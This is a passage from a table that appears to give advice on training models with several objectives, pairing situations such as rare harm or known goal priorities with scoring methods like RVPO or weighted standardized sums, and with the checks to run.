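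| A model that is rarely harmful, with no fixed limit to meet | RVPO with a pass-or-fail safety score | checks of responses that fail only on safety |
| Two or three goals with known priorities and no firm limit | weighted sum of separately standardized scores | several trial runs, repeated when a scorer changes |
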